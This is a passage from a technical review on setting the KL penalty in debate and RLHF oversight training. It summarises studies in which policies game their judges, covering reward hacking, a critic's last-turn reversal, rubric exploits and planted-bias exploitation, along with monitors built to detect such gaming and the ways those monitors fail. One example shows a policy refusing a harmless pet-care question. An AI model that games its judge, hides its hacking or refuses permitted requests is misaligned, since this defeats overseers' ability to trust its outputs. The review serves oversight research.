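Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which the critic learned to exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter open model, working on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics. The weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. The training description lists a plain policy-gradient method and no KL penalty.

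In the longest version of the debate, the proposer could answer the critique, and the critic then had the last word. The critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then call it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Within about 50 training steps, the weak judge's agreement with the truth began to fall sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Agreement also fell with a judge as capable as the debaters, but more slowly.

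The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems still kept rising. With the weak judge, its final accuracy was between that of the run without a critic and that of the run trained on true answers. This result comes from one random seed, and the methods were hard to tell apart with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues also note that the starting policy could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why the researchers weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

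Accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because training responds to differences between scores. The algorithm compared eight attempts at each problem with their own average, so an attack that lowered all eight scores equally had no effect on the proposer. Subtracting a constant from every score also leaves the exact solution, π*, unchanged. As Elasky and colleagues argued, wrongly rejecting a good answer does less harm than accepting a bad one.

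Harsh critiques would matter more in a run with a KL penalty. Suppose correct answers normally score 0.3 above wrong ones, and a dominant critic reduces the gap to 0.03. A β of 0.05 would then hold the proposer back as strongly as a β of 0.5 did before. A fixed penalty that suited the start of a debate run could therefore become far too strong later. The developer could watch for this by tracking the spread of the judge's scores, but a shrinking spread might also mean that the answers had become equally good.

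### Pressure on one debater at a time

When both debaters train together, it is hard to know which of them caused a change in accuracy. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a scalable oversight research group, separated their effects by using best-of-n instead of training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some tests it also wrote 20 rebuttals per critique. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

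The researchers simulate a best-of-m critic by calculating the average score a solution would get if the critic always used the most damaging of m randomly chosen critiques. They then simulate the proposer by drawing n solutions and keeping the one with the highest adjusted score. The values of n and m control the optimization pressure on the proposer and the critic, respectively.

Best-of-n sampling changes no weights, so the tests need no KL penalty. Instead, n controls how far the output can move from the original model's distribution. At n = 20, the largest value used for the proposer, the best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of only about 2.05 nats, but that was enough to change the results.

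On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, raising n from 1 to 20 with the judge alone increased the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the same increase raised accuracy by about 20 points. With the same model and judge, a budget of 2 nats was thus too large for the programming problems but still helped on the puzzles. A developer who tuned the budget on the puzzles and reused it for code would have lowered accuracy on the code.

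Adding a critique removed the decline on LiveCodeBench, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On formal proofs in Lean, however, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate. Some accuracy curves with a critic also began to fall at the highest n, which Arcadia Alignment takes as a possible early sign of exploitation.

Putting pressure on the critic made no clear difference on any of the three tasks. The estimates are noisy because the main tests had only 28 problems, and generating the debates cost roughly $500 per problem. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, generally because it found a numerical counterexample. It hurt on one, because the calculation was too hard for even the best of ten critiques.

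In one example, the proposer guessed a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The judge put 59% on the proposer after a weak critique and 0% after a strong one, which tested the formula on two points joined to a centre. The formula gives 6 for this case, and the strong critique said the correct value is 4. The correct value is actually 5, because it takes one step to reach the first point and an average of four more to reach the second. Selecting critiques by the judge's verdict therefore rewarded this one for a persuasive but wrong number, though it was right that the formula fails.

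These tests seem to conflict with the finding by Kenton and colleagues that an untrained critic was no better than no critic. A difference in optimisation pressure may explain the conflict. Best-of-n can select only from solutions the model already writes, and 50 samples are unlikely to contain a trick that appears once in a million answers. Long training can make such a trick common, and the model can then use it on every problem, as happened with the impersonated judge. A fixed critic may be adequate at 2 nats and still fail after thousands of updates. Arcadia Alignment likewise warns that its method can't detect exploits that work across questions, and that a good result at this stage is necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

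### Earlier debates with assigned sides

Early debate training gave each debater an answer to defend. A 2023 Anthropic update on such work, which used multiple-choice questions about short stories, found no significant gain in judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear improvement. Its debaters, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, could read the whole story. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages that the debaters quoted.

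Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The researchers found no such improvement when they trained a lone model to persuade the judge of an assigned answer, right or wrong. Because one debater always argued for the correct answer, the experiment tested whether debate helps a judge choose between two given answers, not whether training makes a model propose better ones.

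This is the one experiment here whose training loss contains an explicit KL coefficient. Arnesen and colleagues used a version of DPO in which the judge's confidence determines how strongly the policy should prefer one speech to another. They multiply the judge score by a scale factor, s, before converting the difference between two speeches into a target probability. Apart from a small extra term that favours the better speech, the loss is lowest when, for every pair of speeches,

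β · (difference in log[π(y)/π₀(y)]) = s · (difference in judge score).

Dividing by β gives the exact solution from the start of the report, with β/s in place of β. A developer who wanted to reuse the paper's β would therefore also need its value of s and a judge with a similar spread of confidence.

They also compared three ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. In head-to-head debates, debaters trained on the confidence itself beat those trained on its logarithm or its log odds, winning just under 60% of the time against each. A developer can make this comparison without honesty labels, because it depends only on the judge's verdicts. In two-sided debates, win rate was a useful guide because judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill. For the lone persuader, judge accuracy did not rise with win rate, so choosing settings by win rate would only have made the model more persuasive.

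## Warning signs that need no honesty labels

Researchers have proposed several signals that change when a policy starts to exploit its judge and that a developer can track without measuring honesty. To use one, a developer would typically lower β from one run to the next, or let a single run continue, record the signal at each point, and keep the last policy from before the signal changed. Researchers validated these signals only where they knew the truth or had a stand-in for it, such as stored answers, a planted bias or GPT-4's verdicts, so on a task without labels the developer has to assume that the signal still works.

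### Exploitation can start before the peak

Even a signal that perfectly detected the start of exploitation would not show where true quality peaks. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, with no KL penalty, against judges that could not see the correct answers. Wang measured exploitation as the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, rescaled so that 0 is the rate before training and 1 means the judge accepts them all, and counted exploitation as having begun when this measure reached 0.3. In 33 of 42 runs, that happened before the accuracy of the policy's sampled answers peaked, so a developer who stopped training at the first sign would usually have stopped too early.

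Stopping early would probably have sacrificed little in this experiment. In the four settings that Wang checked, accuracy rose mainly because the policy sampled its most likely answers more consistently. When it always took the most likely next token, its accuracy hardly changed.

Exploitation also began at different KL divergences. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and 3-billion judge, it began at 5.0 to 7.3 nats. With the 1.5-billion policy and 7-billion judge, it began at 13.5 to 15.8 nats in the two runs that recorded it. KL divergence alone is therefore a poor warning sign, because a level that is harmless with one policy and judge can be well past the start of exploitation with another.

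### A judge kept out of training

The most direct signal is the score of a second judge that has no influence on training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) split its preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, then optimised the policy against one and scored the policy's answers with the other. The two scores agreed early in training and diverged later. A widening gap suggests that the policy is learning something specific to the training judge, and a fall in the second judge's score is a stronger warning.

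*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with rubrics, lists of criteria that an answer should meet. A verifier model decided which criteria each answer met, and this set the reward. A panel of stronger models, kept out of training, checked the same answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training score rose sharply on medical and science questions, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the two scores stayed close.

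Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much of the newly earned credit the whole panel rejected. In the GPT-OSS-120B runs, this was 15–21% for medicine and 19–28% for science, with no upward trend. Since a fairly high rejection rate can be normal, a developer would have to watch for a change in the rate. The researchers say their panel is a stronger reference but not ground truth.

A panel that uses the same rubric can also miss the rubric's faults. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from the same study in which the rubric verifier preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing some statement, so the policy had learned to include more. Its answers became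 more complete but less concise and less accurate. A held-out judge should therefore be a different model from the training judge and have different instructions.

Using the training judge to score answers to new questions is not a substitute, because a trick that fools the judge in training can also work on new questions. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) ran this test and found that the score on held-out questions rose along with the training score. This is evidence that the gains were not confined to the training questions, but it does not rule out such a trick. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure reliability across judges.

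For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful held-out judge as a proxy for the truth, while smaller models serve as the policy and the training judge. They have not tested this yet. This method could show which settings work for the smaller models, but a developer training its most capable model has no stronger judge to hold out and would have to assume the same settings carry over.

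A held-out judge that is weaker than the policy can also cause false alarms. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) marked models' answers by whether they matched a judge model's own answers. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because correct answers were marked wrong whenever the judge's own answer was wrong. A held-out score may therefore level off because the policy has become more accurate than the judge.

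*EvalStop* (2026) automatically ends a training run after an evaluation score falls a set number of times in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. In its tests, 98% of the runs it stopped involved reward hacking, and that share stayed at 91% or more when the score was moderately noisy. It stopped 99% of the runs that involved reward hacking. But the rule needs a score that falls when quality falls, and a held-out judge may not provide one.

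### When two judges make the same mistakes

Suppose two judges share 80% of their exploitable errors, so that four in five of the exploits that fool the training judge also fool the held-out one. Both judges give honest answers 0.5 and give 0.9 to any exploit that fools them. A judge that sees through an exploit gives it 0.1, which is its true value. Before training, every answer is honest and both judges' average score is 0.5. After some training, 30% of the answers are exploits:

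| What the policy exploits | Training judge | Held-out judge | Gap | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error that both judges make | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.38 |
| A mix of errors, 80% of them shared | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| One error that only the training judge makes | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

With the mix of errors, true value has fallen by 0.12, but the held-out score has risen by 0.07. A sample of 500 answers would be enough to measure the 0.05 gap between the two judges' scores. Interpreting the gap is harder, because scores can also diverge for harmless reasons, such as the judges weighing length differently.

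A policy is also likely to settle on one trick that works, as the proposer did when it impersonated the judge. If the trick is equally likely to exploit any of the training judge's errors, the gap has an 80% chance of staying at zero. In that case, more training wouldn't reveal the problem. Even with exploits in 90% of answers, both judges' scores would be 0.86, while the true value would be 0.14.

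Recent measurements suggest that language models share many errors, though none is directly comparable to the 80% figure. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they agreed 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

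Choosing a held-out judge from a different company seems to help only a little. In the same study, models from the same developer agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often, after accounting for accuracy and other recorded features. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their developers and architectures differed. Replacing both judges with better models may therefore reduce the total number of errors but increase the proportion they share.

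Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how strongly the wrong options attract other models. The correction helps show whether two models are unusually alike, but it should do little to reassure a developer, because a tempting error fools both judges whether or not they are related, and a policy trained to persuade is likely to find it.

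Adding more judges may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one without the answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models made some of the same confident errors on hard science questions, but its sample of 46 questions is too small to be strong evidence.

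All of these studies used questions with fixed options. Two judges reading long arguments may share more or fewer errors than they would on such questions, and a developer can't measure how many without knowing which arguments are wrong.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

In an ensemble, several reward models score the same answer, and the spread of their scores is the label-free signal. If four models score an exploit at 0.9 and a fifth scores it at 0.1, the mean is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.32. If all five score the exploit at 0.9, the standard deviation is zero, as it would be for an excellent answer that all five score at 0.9.

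Researchers have mostly put this disagreement between reward models into the reward instead of using it to decide when to stop. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained policies on the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models, or on the mean score minus a penalty for disagreement. Using a gold reward model to measure true quality, they found that these rewards reduced over-optimisation, and that adding a small KL penalty prevented it. This suggests that a better reward can make a weaker penalty safe, but it doesn't show that a developer could find the right β by watching for disagreement.

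*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) was less optimistic. It found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because sometimes every member makes similar errors. Ensembles were more robust when each member came from a separate pretraining run (the initial training on large amounts of text) than when all members came from the same one.

### Signals inside the reward model

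Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for exploitation in a reward model's internal representation of each answer. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses an answer into a short vector, typically 128 or 256 numbers, and computes the score from it. Training favors vectors that keep the information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest.

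To compute the signal, they first collect the vectors for the reference model's answers and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The squared distance of a new answer's vector s from these answers is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far an answer is from the average reference answer, counting a deviation more heavily in directions where the reference answers vary little. If the reference answers follow a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 and exceeds 168 for only about 1% of them. The share of the policy's answers above 168 starts near 1%, and a sharp rise in that share is a warning sign.

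Miao and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompts from 15 datasets. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs that used an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 identified the exploits with a prompt that listed repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. In one example, a user asked for information about keeping a chinchilla, and the policy refused on ethical grounds. Anyone who reads such an answer can see the fault, so the tests do not show whether the signal would detect a convincing falsehood.

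The researchers also used the signal to choose settings, which is close to what a developer choosing β would want. For one model, they varied how strongly InfoRM compresses its input. Outliers rose late in training when the compression weight was below 0.1 and stayed low from 0.1 upwards, so they chose 0.1. GPT-4's comparisons of the resulting policies also favoured 0.1. This is encouraging, but the reported candidates were tenfold steps apart, so the result only shows that the signal can identify the right order of magnitude. They set the KL coefficient without the signal, by trying eight values between 0.0001 and 1 and adjusting it by hand for the best results.

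Stopping a run when outliers increased also improved results with an ordinary reward model, and the stopped policy beat one trained with a KL penalty. The comparison used GPT-4 win rates on two datasets, so it does not show how many steps the stopping point was from the true peak.

One set of their results suggests that a single β may not suit every kind of prompt. They trained each policy on an even mixture of requests for help and potentially harmful requests, then compared it with a policy trained using InfoRM. For Llama 2 7B, the InfoRM policy won or lost against an ordinary reward model as follows, with ties making up the rest:

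| Opponent's training | Helpful prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | won 58.5%, lost 13.9% | won 63.6%, lost 7.6% |
| KL penalty | won 64.4%, lost 9.9% | won 34.9%, lost 28.4% |

The KL penalty made the opponent slightly weaker on helpful prompts but much stronger on harmful ones, where exploitation was more common. Averaging a signal over all prompts would hide this difference, so a developer should compute the signal separately for each type of task.

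To use InfoRM's signal, a developer would need to train InfoRM itself, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space did not reliably correspond to exploits. The signal also shares a weakness with the KL penalty. Because it measures distance from the reference model's answers, it can flag an unusually good answer and may miss a falsehood written in the reference model's usual style.

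The same group also proposed a signal inside the policy called energy loss, which compares the size of the internal state entering the final layer with that of the state leaving it. They found that energy loss rose excessively when policies exploited the reward, and they used it as a training penalty.

### Changes in the answers and the verdicts

Some warning signs can be seen without access to a model's internals. Kenton and colleagues found that when the proposer exploited a judge working alone, the judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A judge that has stopped checking the solution has less to write, so a developer could watch for this with little effort by tracking the length of its verdicts. But the paper reports only the overall decline, so it is unclear how long the responses were when accuracy peaked.

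Shorter verdicts don't necessarily indicate exploitation either. With the weakened judge, responses became shorter under every protocol, including debate with a rebuttal, where the judge's reliability held up best. A judge could also write less because the solutions had become clearer.

The answers may show no obvious change. In one of Wang's runs, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer. In another setting, wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens, compared with 183 for other wrong answers, so a monitor that flagged unusually long answers would have missed them.

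Comparing answers from different stages of training can reveal changes that are invisible in a single answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting a known bias in a judge. A 4-billion-parameter policy received an extra 0.5 on its usual score whenever an answer contained a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. Exploitation began when the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers.

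The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. An AI agent then received the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from those six runs, without being told about the bias, and estimated when exploitation began. It could compare early and late answers, run calculations and narrow down the starting step. The researchers also tried a simpler monitor that read each answer in isolation:

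| Task and planted bias | Actual start (training step) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, answer format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Health, blessings | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |

The agent's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. The worst was 82 steps late, on the format bias, which was also the slowest to spread. No other label-free signal in these experiments matched a known starting point as closely. Still, the planted features were easy to describe and count once the agent had noticed them, and a subtle error in an argument might not be. The comparison also covers only runs where exploitation occurred, so it can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

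Detectors that read one answer at a time can still be useful if a developer tracks how many answers they flag. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested off-the-shelf language models on examples of reward hacking from eleven public datasets. On open-ended tasks, the chance that a model ranked a hacked example above a clean one ranged from 82% to 96%. If the scores for hacked and clean answers are each normally distributed with equal spread, and the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of clean answers, the best detector catches 57% of hacks and the worst catches 15%. If a tenth of answers then become hacks, the share flagged rises from 1% to 6.6% with the best detector and to 2.4% with the worst. Either rise would be easy to see in a few thousand answers, although a harmless change in the policy's style could also increase this share. The four strongest models did worse on tasks where an AI system uses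 tools over many steps.

### Choosing with a signal or training on it

A useful warning signal can become unreliable if the developer adds it to the reward. Suppose the reward is the judge score, minus 0.5 if a detector flags the answer, and β is 0.05. Under the exact solution, the penalty multiplies the odds of an exploit that the detector misses, relative to an equally persuasive one that it flags, by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000. Training would remove the flagged exploits and favour the others, so a low number of flags would no longer be good evidence of honesty. The lie detectors in the FAR.AI experiments created a similar incentive through the preference labels.

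Miao and colleagues use their distance measure as a training penalty as well as a warning sign. Policies trained with the penalty produced few outliers, but this is weak evidence that they had stopped exploiting the reward, because the penalty applies to the same distance that defines an outlier. Their GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence because GPT-4 was not used in training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a detector on exploits that another policy has found, then uses it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. That may block known exploits, but the policy is still rewarded for any that the detector misses.

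In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) raise the same concern about models trained to write code, arguing that intervening during training encourages them to hide their hacking. Before a run starts, they instead predict when detectable hacking will become dominant, using a simulator trained on a handful of smaller runs. Using these predictions to order the training tasks, they found schedules that let models train for 96.6% longer without hacking. The policy never receives the prediction as a reward, but choosing the schedule in which detectable hacking appears latest could still favour one whose hacking is harder to detect.

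Using a signal once to select a run puts far less pressure on it than training on it would, partly because the policy receives no reward for avoiding the signal. Suppose a developer trains with eight values of β, and each run has a 2% chance of exploiting the judge without changing the signal. The chance of selecting such a run is at most 8 × 2%, or 16%, however the developer chooses. But if the judges share most of their errors, the chance for each run could be far above 2%, and the bound would be useless.

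Picking the run with the highest held-out score can select a dishonest one. In the two-judge example, a run that exploits an error both judges share has a held-out score of 0.62, while an honest run with better answers might score 0.58. It is safer to use the held-out judge only to reject runs where the gap widens, and not to rank the runs that remain. The run that exploits the shared error would still pass this check, but fooling both judges would no longer give it an advantage.

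Reusing the held-out judge weakens its protection. A developer who consults it while adjusting β, the debate rules, the critic's word limit and the training questions might compare 50 runs, and at 2% per run the bound reaches 100%. For a fresh check, the developer could keep a third judge out of training and selection and consult it only after choosing β. This judge would need to be as different as possible from the other two, since it can't reveal an error that all three share.

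## Tuning on tasks where the truth is known

A developer who lacks labels for the tasks that matter can choose β using tasks that have them. For example, the developer could train debaters on competition mathematics at several values of β, keep the value that gives the most correct answers, and use it for research questions that nobody can check. This works only if true quality peaks at a similar β on both kinds of task.

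### How the peak moves between tasks

In the three-answer example from the theory section, average true value peaks at β = 0.076 when exploits are worth nothing. The table shows what a developer would get by keeping that β when one feature of the task changes. The reference model's average true value is 0.50 in every row.

| Change to the task | Best β | KL at the best β (nats) | True value at the best β | True value at β = 0.076 |
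|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 1.3 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Exploit scores 0.85, not 0.9 | 0.050 | 3.4 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Exploit scores 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Superior answer half as common | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Superior answer a fifth as common | None beats the reference | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

On hard tasks, a weak judge is probably easier to fool and good answers are probably rarer. Both differences require a stronger penalty, so a β tuned on easy tasks is likely to be too weak for hard ones. A β that is too weak also does more harm than one that is too strong. If the exploit scores 1.0, keeping β at 0.076 makes 32% of answers exploits and leaves the policy worse than the model it started from. If the exploit scores only 0.85, the same β is too strong, but the policy still achieves 60% of the available gain.

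If the new tasks confuse the judge, its scores may differ less between answers, which can move the peak the other way, because halving every difference between scores also halves the best β. Carrying over a KL budget instead of β avoids this scaling problem, but in the example the best budget varies far more than the best β.

Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that real tasks differ enough for this to matter, since the same best-of-n pressure helped on grid puzzles and hurt on programming problems. Unfamiliar tasks may also need a stronger penalty, since Kenton and colleagues found that tricks for fooling a judge can transfer to new tasks more easily than skill does.

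### Experts who hold back the labels

Sandwiching is an experimental design for testing oversight on tasks where experts know the answers but the overseers do not. Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a research programme. Researchers pick a task that a model can do better than most people but not as well as experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and stop when they believe they have succeeded. Experts check the result only after the non-experts stop. The researchers improve the method and repeat the cycle, aiming for a method that works on the first attempt.

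This design could test a rule for choosing β, the strength of the KL penalty. For instance, the non-experts might lower β until a held-out judge's score stops rising, and the experts would then count the dishonest answers. A rule that passes this test on many tasks would be more useful than a single value of β, because it can give a different β for each task.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with no β to choose, because participants could only chat with a fixed model. They answered either 100 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark or 100 questions about 5,000-word stories with five minutes for each. With the model's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they scored unaided. The analysis excluded one of the five participants on each task for performing too well. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% unaided,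 against 57% for the others. Even when the answers are known, it can be hard to keep the overseers weaker than the model.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software development. A user without programming expertise describes the program they want, and an expert evaluates the outcome but takes no part in producing it. The measure of success is how close the non-expert's supervision comes to the expert's.

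### Stopping early with true labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the non-expert with a small model. At OpenAI, they trained a weak model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model).

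If a weak model is 60% accurate, and a strong model reaches 80% when trained on true labels but 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered 50% of the gap between 60% and 80%. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model.

When the gap between the models was large, the strong model could start copying its supervisor's errors before finishing one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the step with the highest true accuracy raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Stopping when the model best matched the weak labels raised it by only about 5 points. In a separate test on training reward models, stopping by true labels gained about 5 points.

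Burns and colleagues call using true labels to decide when to stop training "cheating", because nobody would have those labels on a task beyond human evaluation. They report the gain only to show how much a better stopping rule could achieve. Using honesty labels from the target task to choose β would be cheating for the same reason.

The stopping point mattered less when an extra training term encouraged the strong model to be confident even when it contradicted its supervisor. For large gaps on the language tasks, this term reduced the benefit of cheating from 15 points to roughly 5. Debate may help in a similar way, since Kenton and colleagues' debate runs stayed close to their peak for longer.

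A stopping step that works on one task may not work on another. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with abundant data, a strong model can learn to correct weak labels if training stops early. The theorem's stopping time depends on properties of the data as well as the learning rate.

The comparison with oversight training is also imperfect because the strong model only imitates fixed labels and earns no reward for finding answers that fool the supervisor. Burns and colleagues leave to future work whether their reward models would remain reliable when a policy optimises against them.

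Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested whether methods that work on one dataset also work on others. Nine AI agents searched for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The agents could submit predictions for scoring against the true labels as often as they liked. On a chat preference dataset, their best method recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for the best of four earlier methods that two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning.

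Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the best method worked on both, while the other recovered 75% of the gap in mathematics but made results worse on code. They allowed each method's settings to be retuned on these datasets, so even the successful transfers do not show that the original settings would have worked. When they tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

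### From easy tasks to hard ones

Labels are most plentiful for easy tasks, so researchers have tested how well training on easy examples prepares a model for hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy examples recovered 70–100% of the gap on hard test questions between a model with no training labels and one trained on hard examples. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that a model trained to evaluate solutions to easier mathematics problems remained useful on harder ones. With human supervision on only the three easiest of five levels, its method could outperform reinforcement learning on final answers from all five.

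Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated questions from six datasets using the results of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model's chance of answering correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability)).

In one study, researchers divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and some models ended up less accurate than before training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that models trained by reinforcement learning on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones.

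*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) is a recent exception. It studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. Training on school mathematics and training on very hard problems both helped, and the final average scores differed by less than two points. But a student that learns from a capable teacher gains nothing by fooling a weak judge, so this result is little help in deciding how to penalise a debater.

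Kordi and colleagues think earlier work may have overestimated generalisation because it relied on human measures of difficulty. Measures such as school grade and expert ratings barely correlated with how hard tasks were for models. So labelled tasks that look almost as hard as the target may differ from it in difficulty more than a developer expects.

Discarding questions whose labels seem wrong can also make the labelled tasks less like the target. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that this filtering can lower the quality of the remaining questions and weaken a strong model's performance on hard questions.

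These studies tested whether skill carries over, but the best β could change even when it does. A developer could check by finding the best β at several levels of difficulty. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.07 to 0.10 as the problems get harder, 0.05 would be too low for still harder ones. However, extrapolating this trend requires knowing how hard the target tasks are, and Kordi and colleagues' method of rating difficulty requires knowing which models answered each question correctly.

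A classic bound on choosing models under distribution shift, when new questions differ from the labelled ones, describes what is missing. For a model that classifies answers as true or false,

error on new questions ≤ error on old questions + difference between the two sets + λ.

The developer can measure the first term with the old labels and estimate the second from unlabelled questions. The third, λ, is the lowest total error that a single model of that type could achieve across both sets, and estimating it requires labels for the new questions. λ is large if the signs of a correct answer change between the sets. For instance, confident, detailed derivations might usually be right in school mathematics but wrong in open research, even if the derivations look alike.

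Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make the same objection to training automated researchers on tasks that are easier to supervise. If nobody can evaluate performance on the real task, nobody can directly measure generalisation to it. They suggest either developing a theory that predicts generalisation or improving evaluation itself. For experiments, they propose tasks that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist can't, and research problems solved after the model's training data ends. Both would probably be better for tuning β than competition mathematics, because they involve the kind of judgement that oversight training is meant to improve.

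### Auditing the critic on each new task

The best penalty also depends on how well the critic exposes false answers, which can vary by task. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 to measure how well a judge labelled a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. Macro-F1 averages the judge's performance on right answers and on wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. If 61% of answers are right, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

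An update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics to the original tests on code and logic puzzles. The judge saw the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence of it (consultancy), or a full debate:

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
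| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

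Debate scored higher than consultancy in seven of the eight cases, but the gains for gpt-oss on code and the smaller Qwen pair on mathematics were too small to distinguish from chance. Of the other five gains, the one for gpt-oss on mathematics is doubtful because the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. With the larger Qwen pair, the critic helped the judge much more on code, where debate added 0.172 compared with the solution alone, than on mathematics, where it added 0.049. A β tuned on code could therefore be too weak for mathematics with the same two models.

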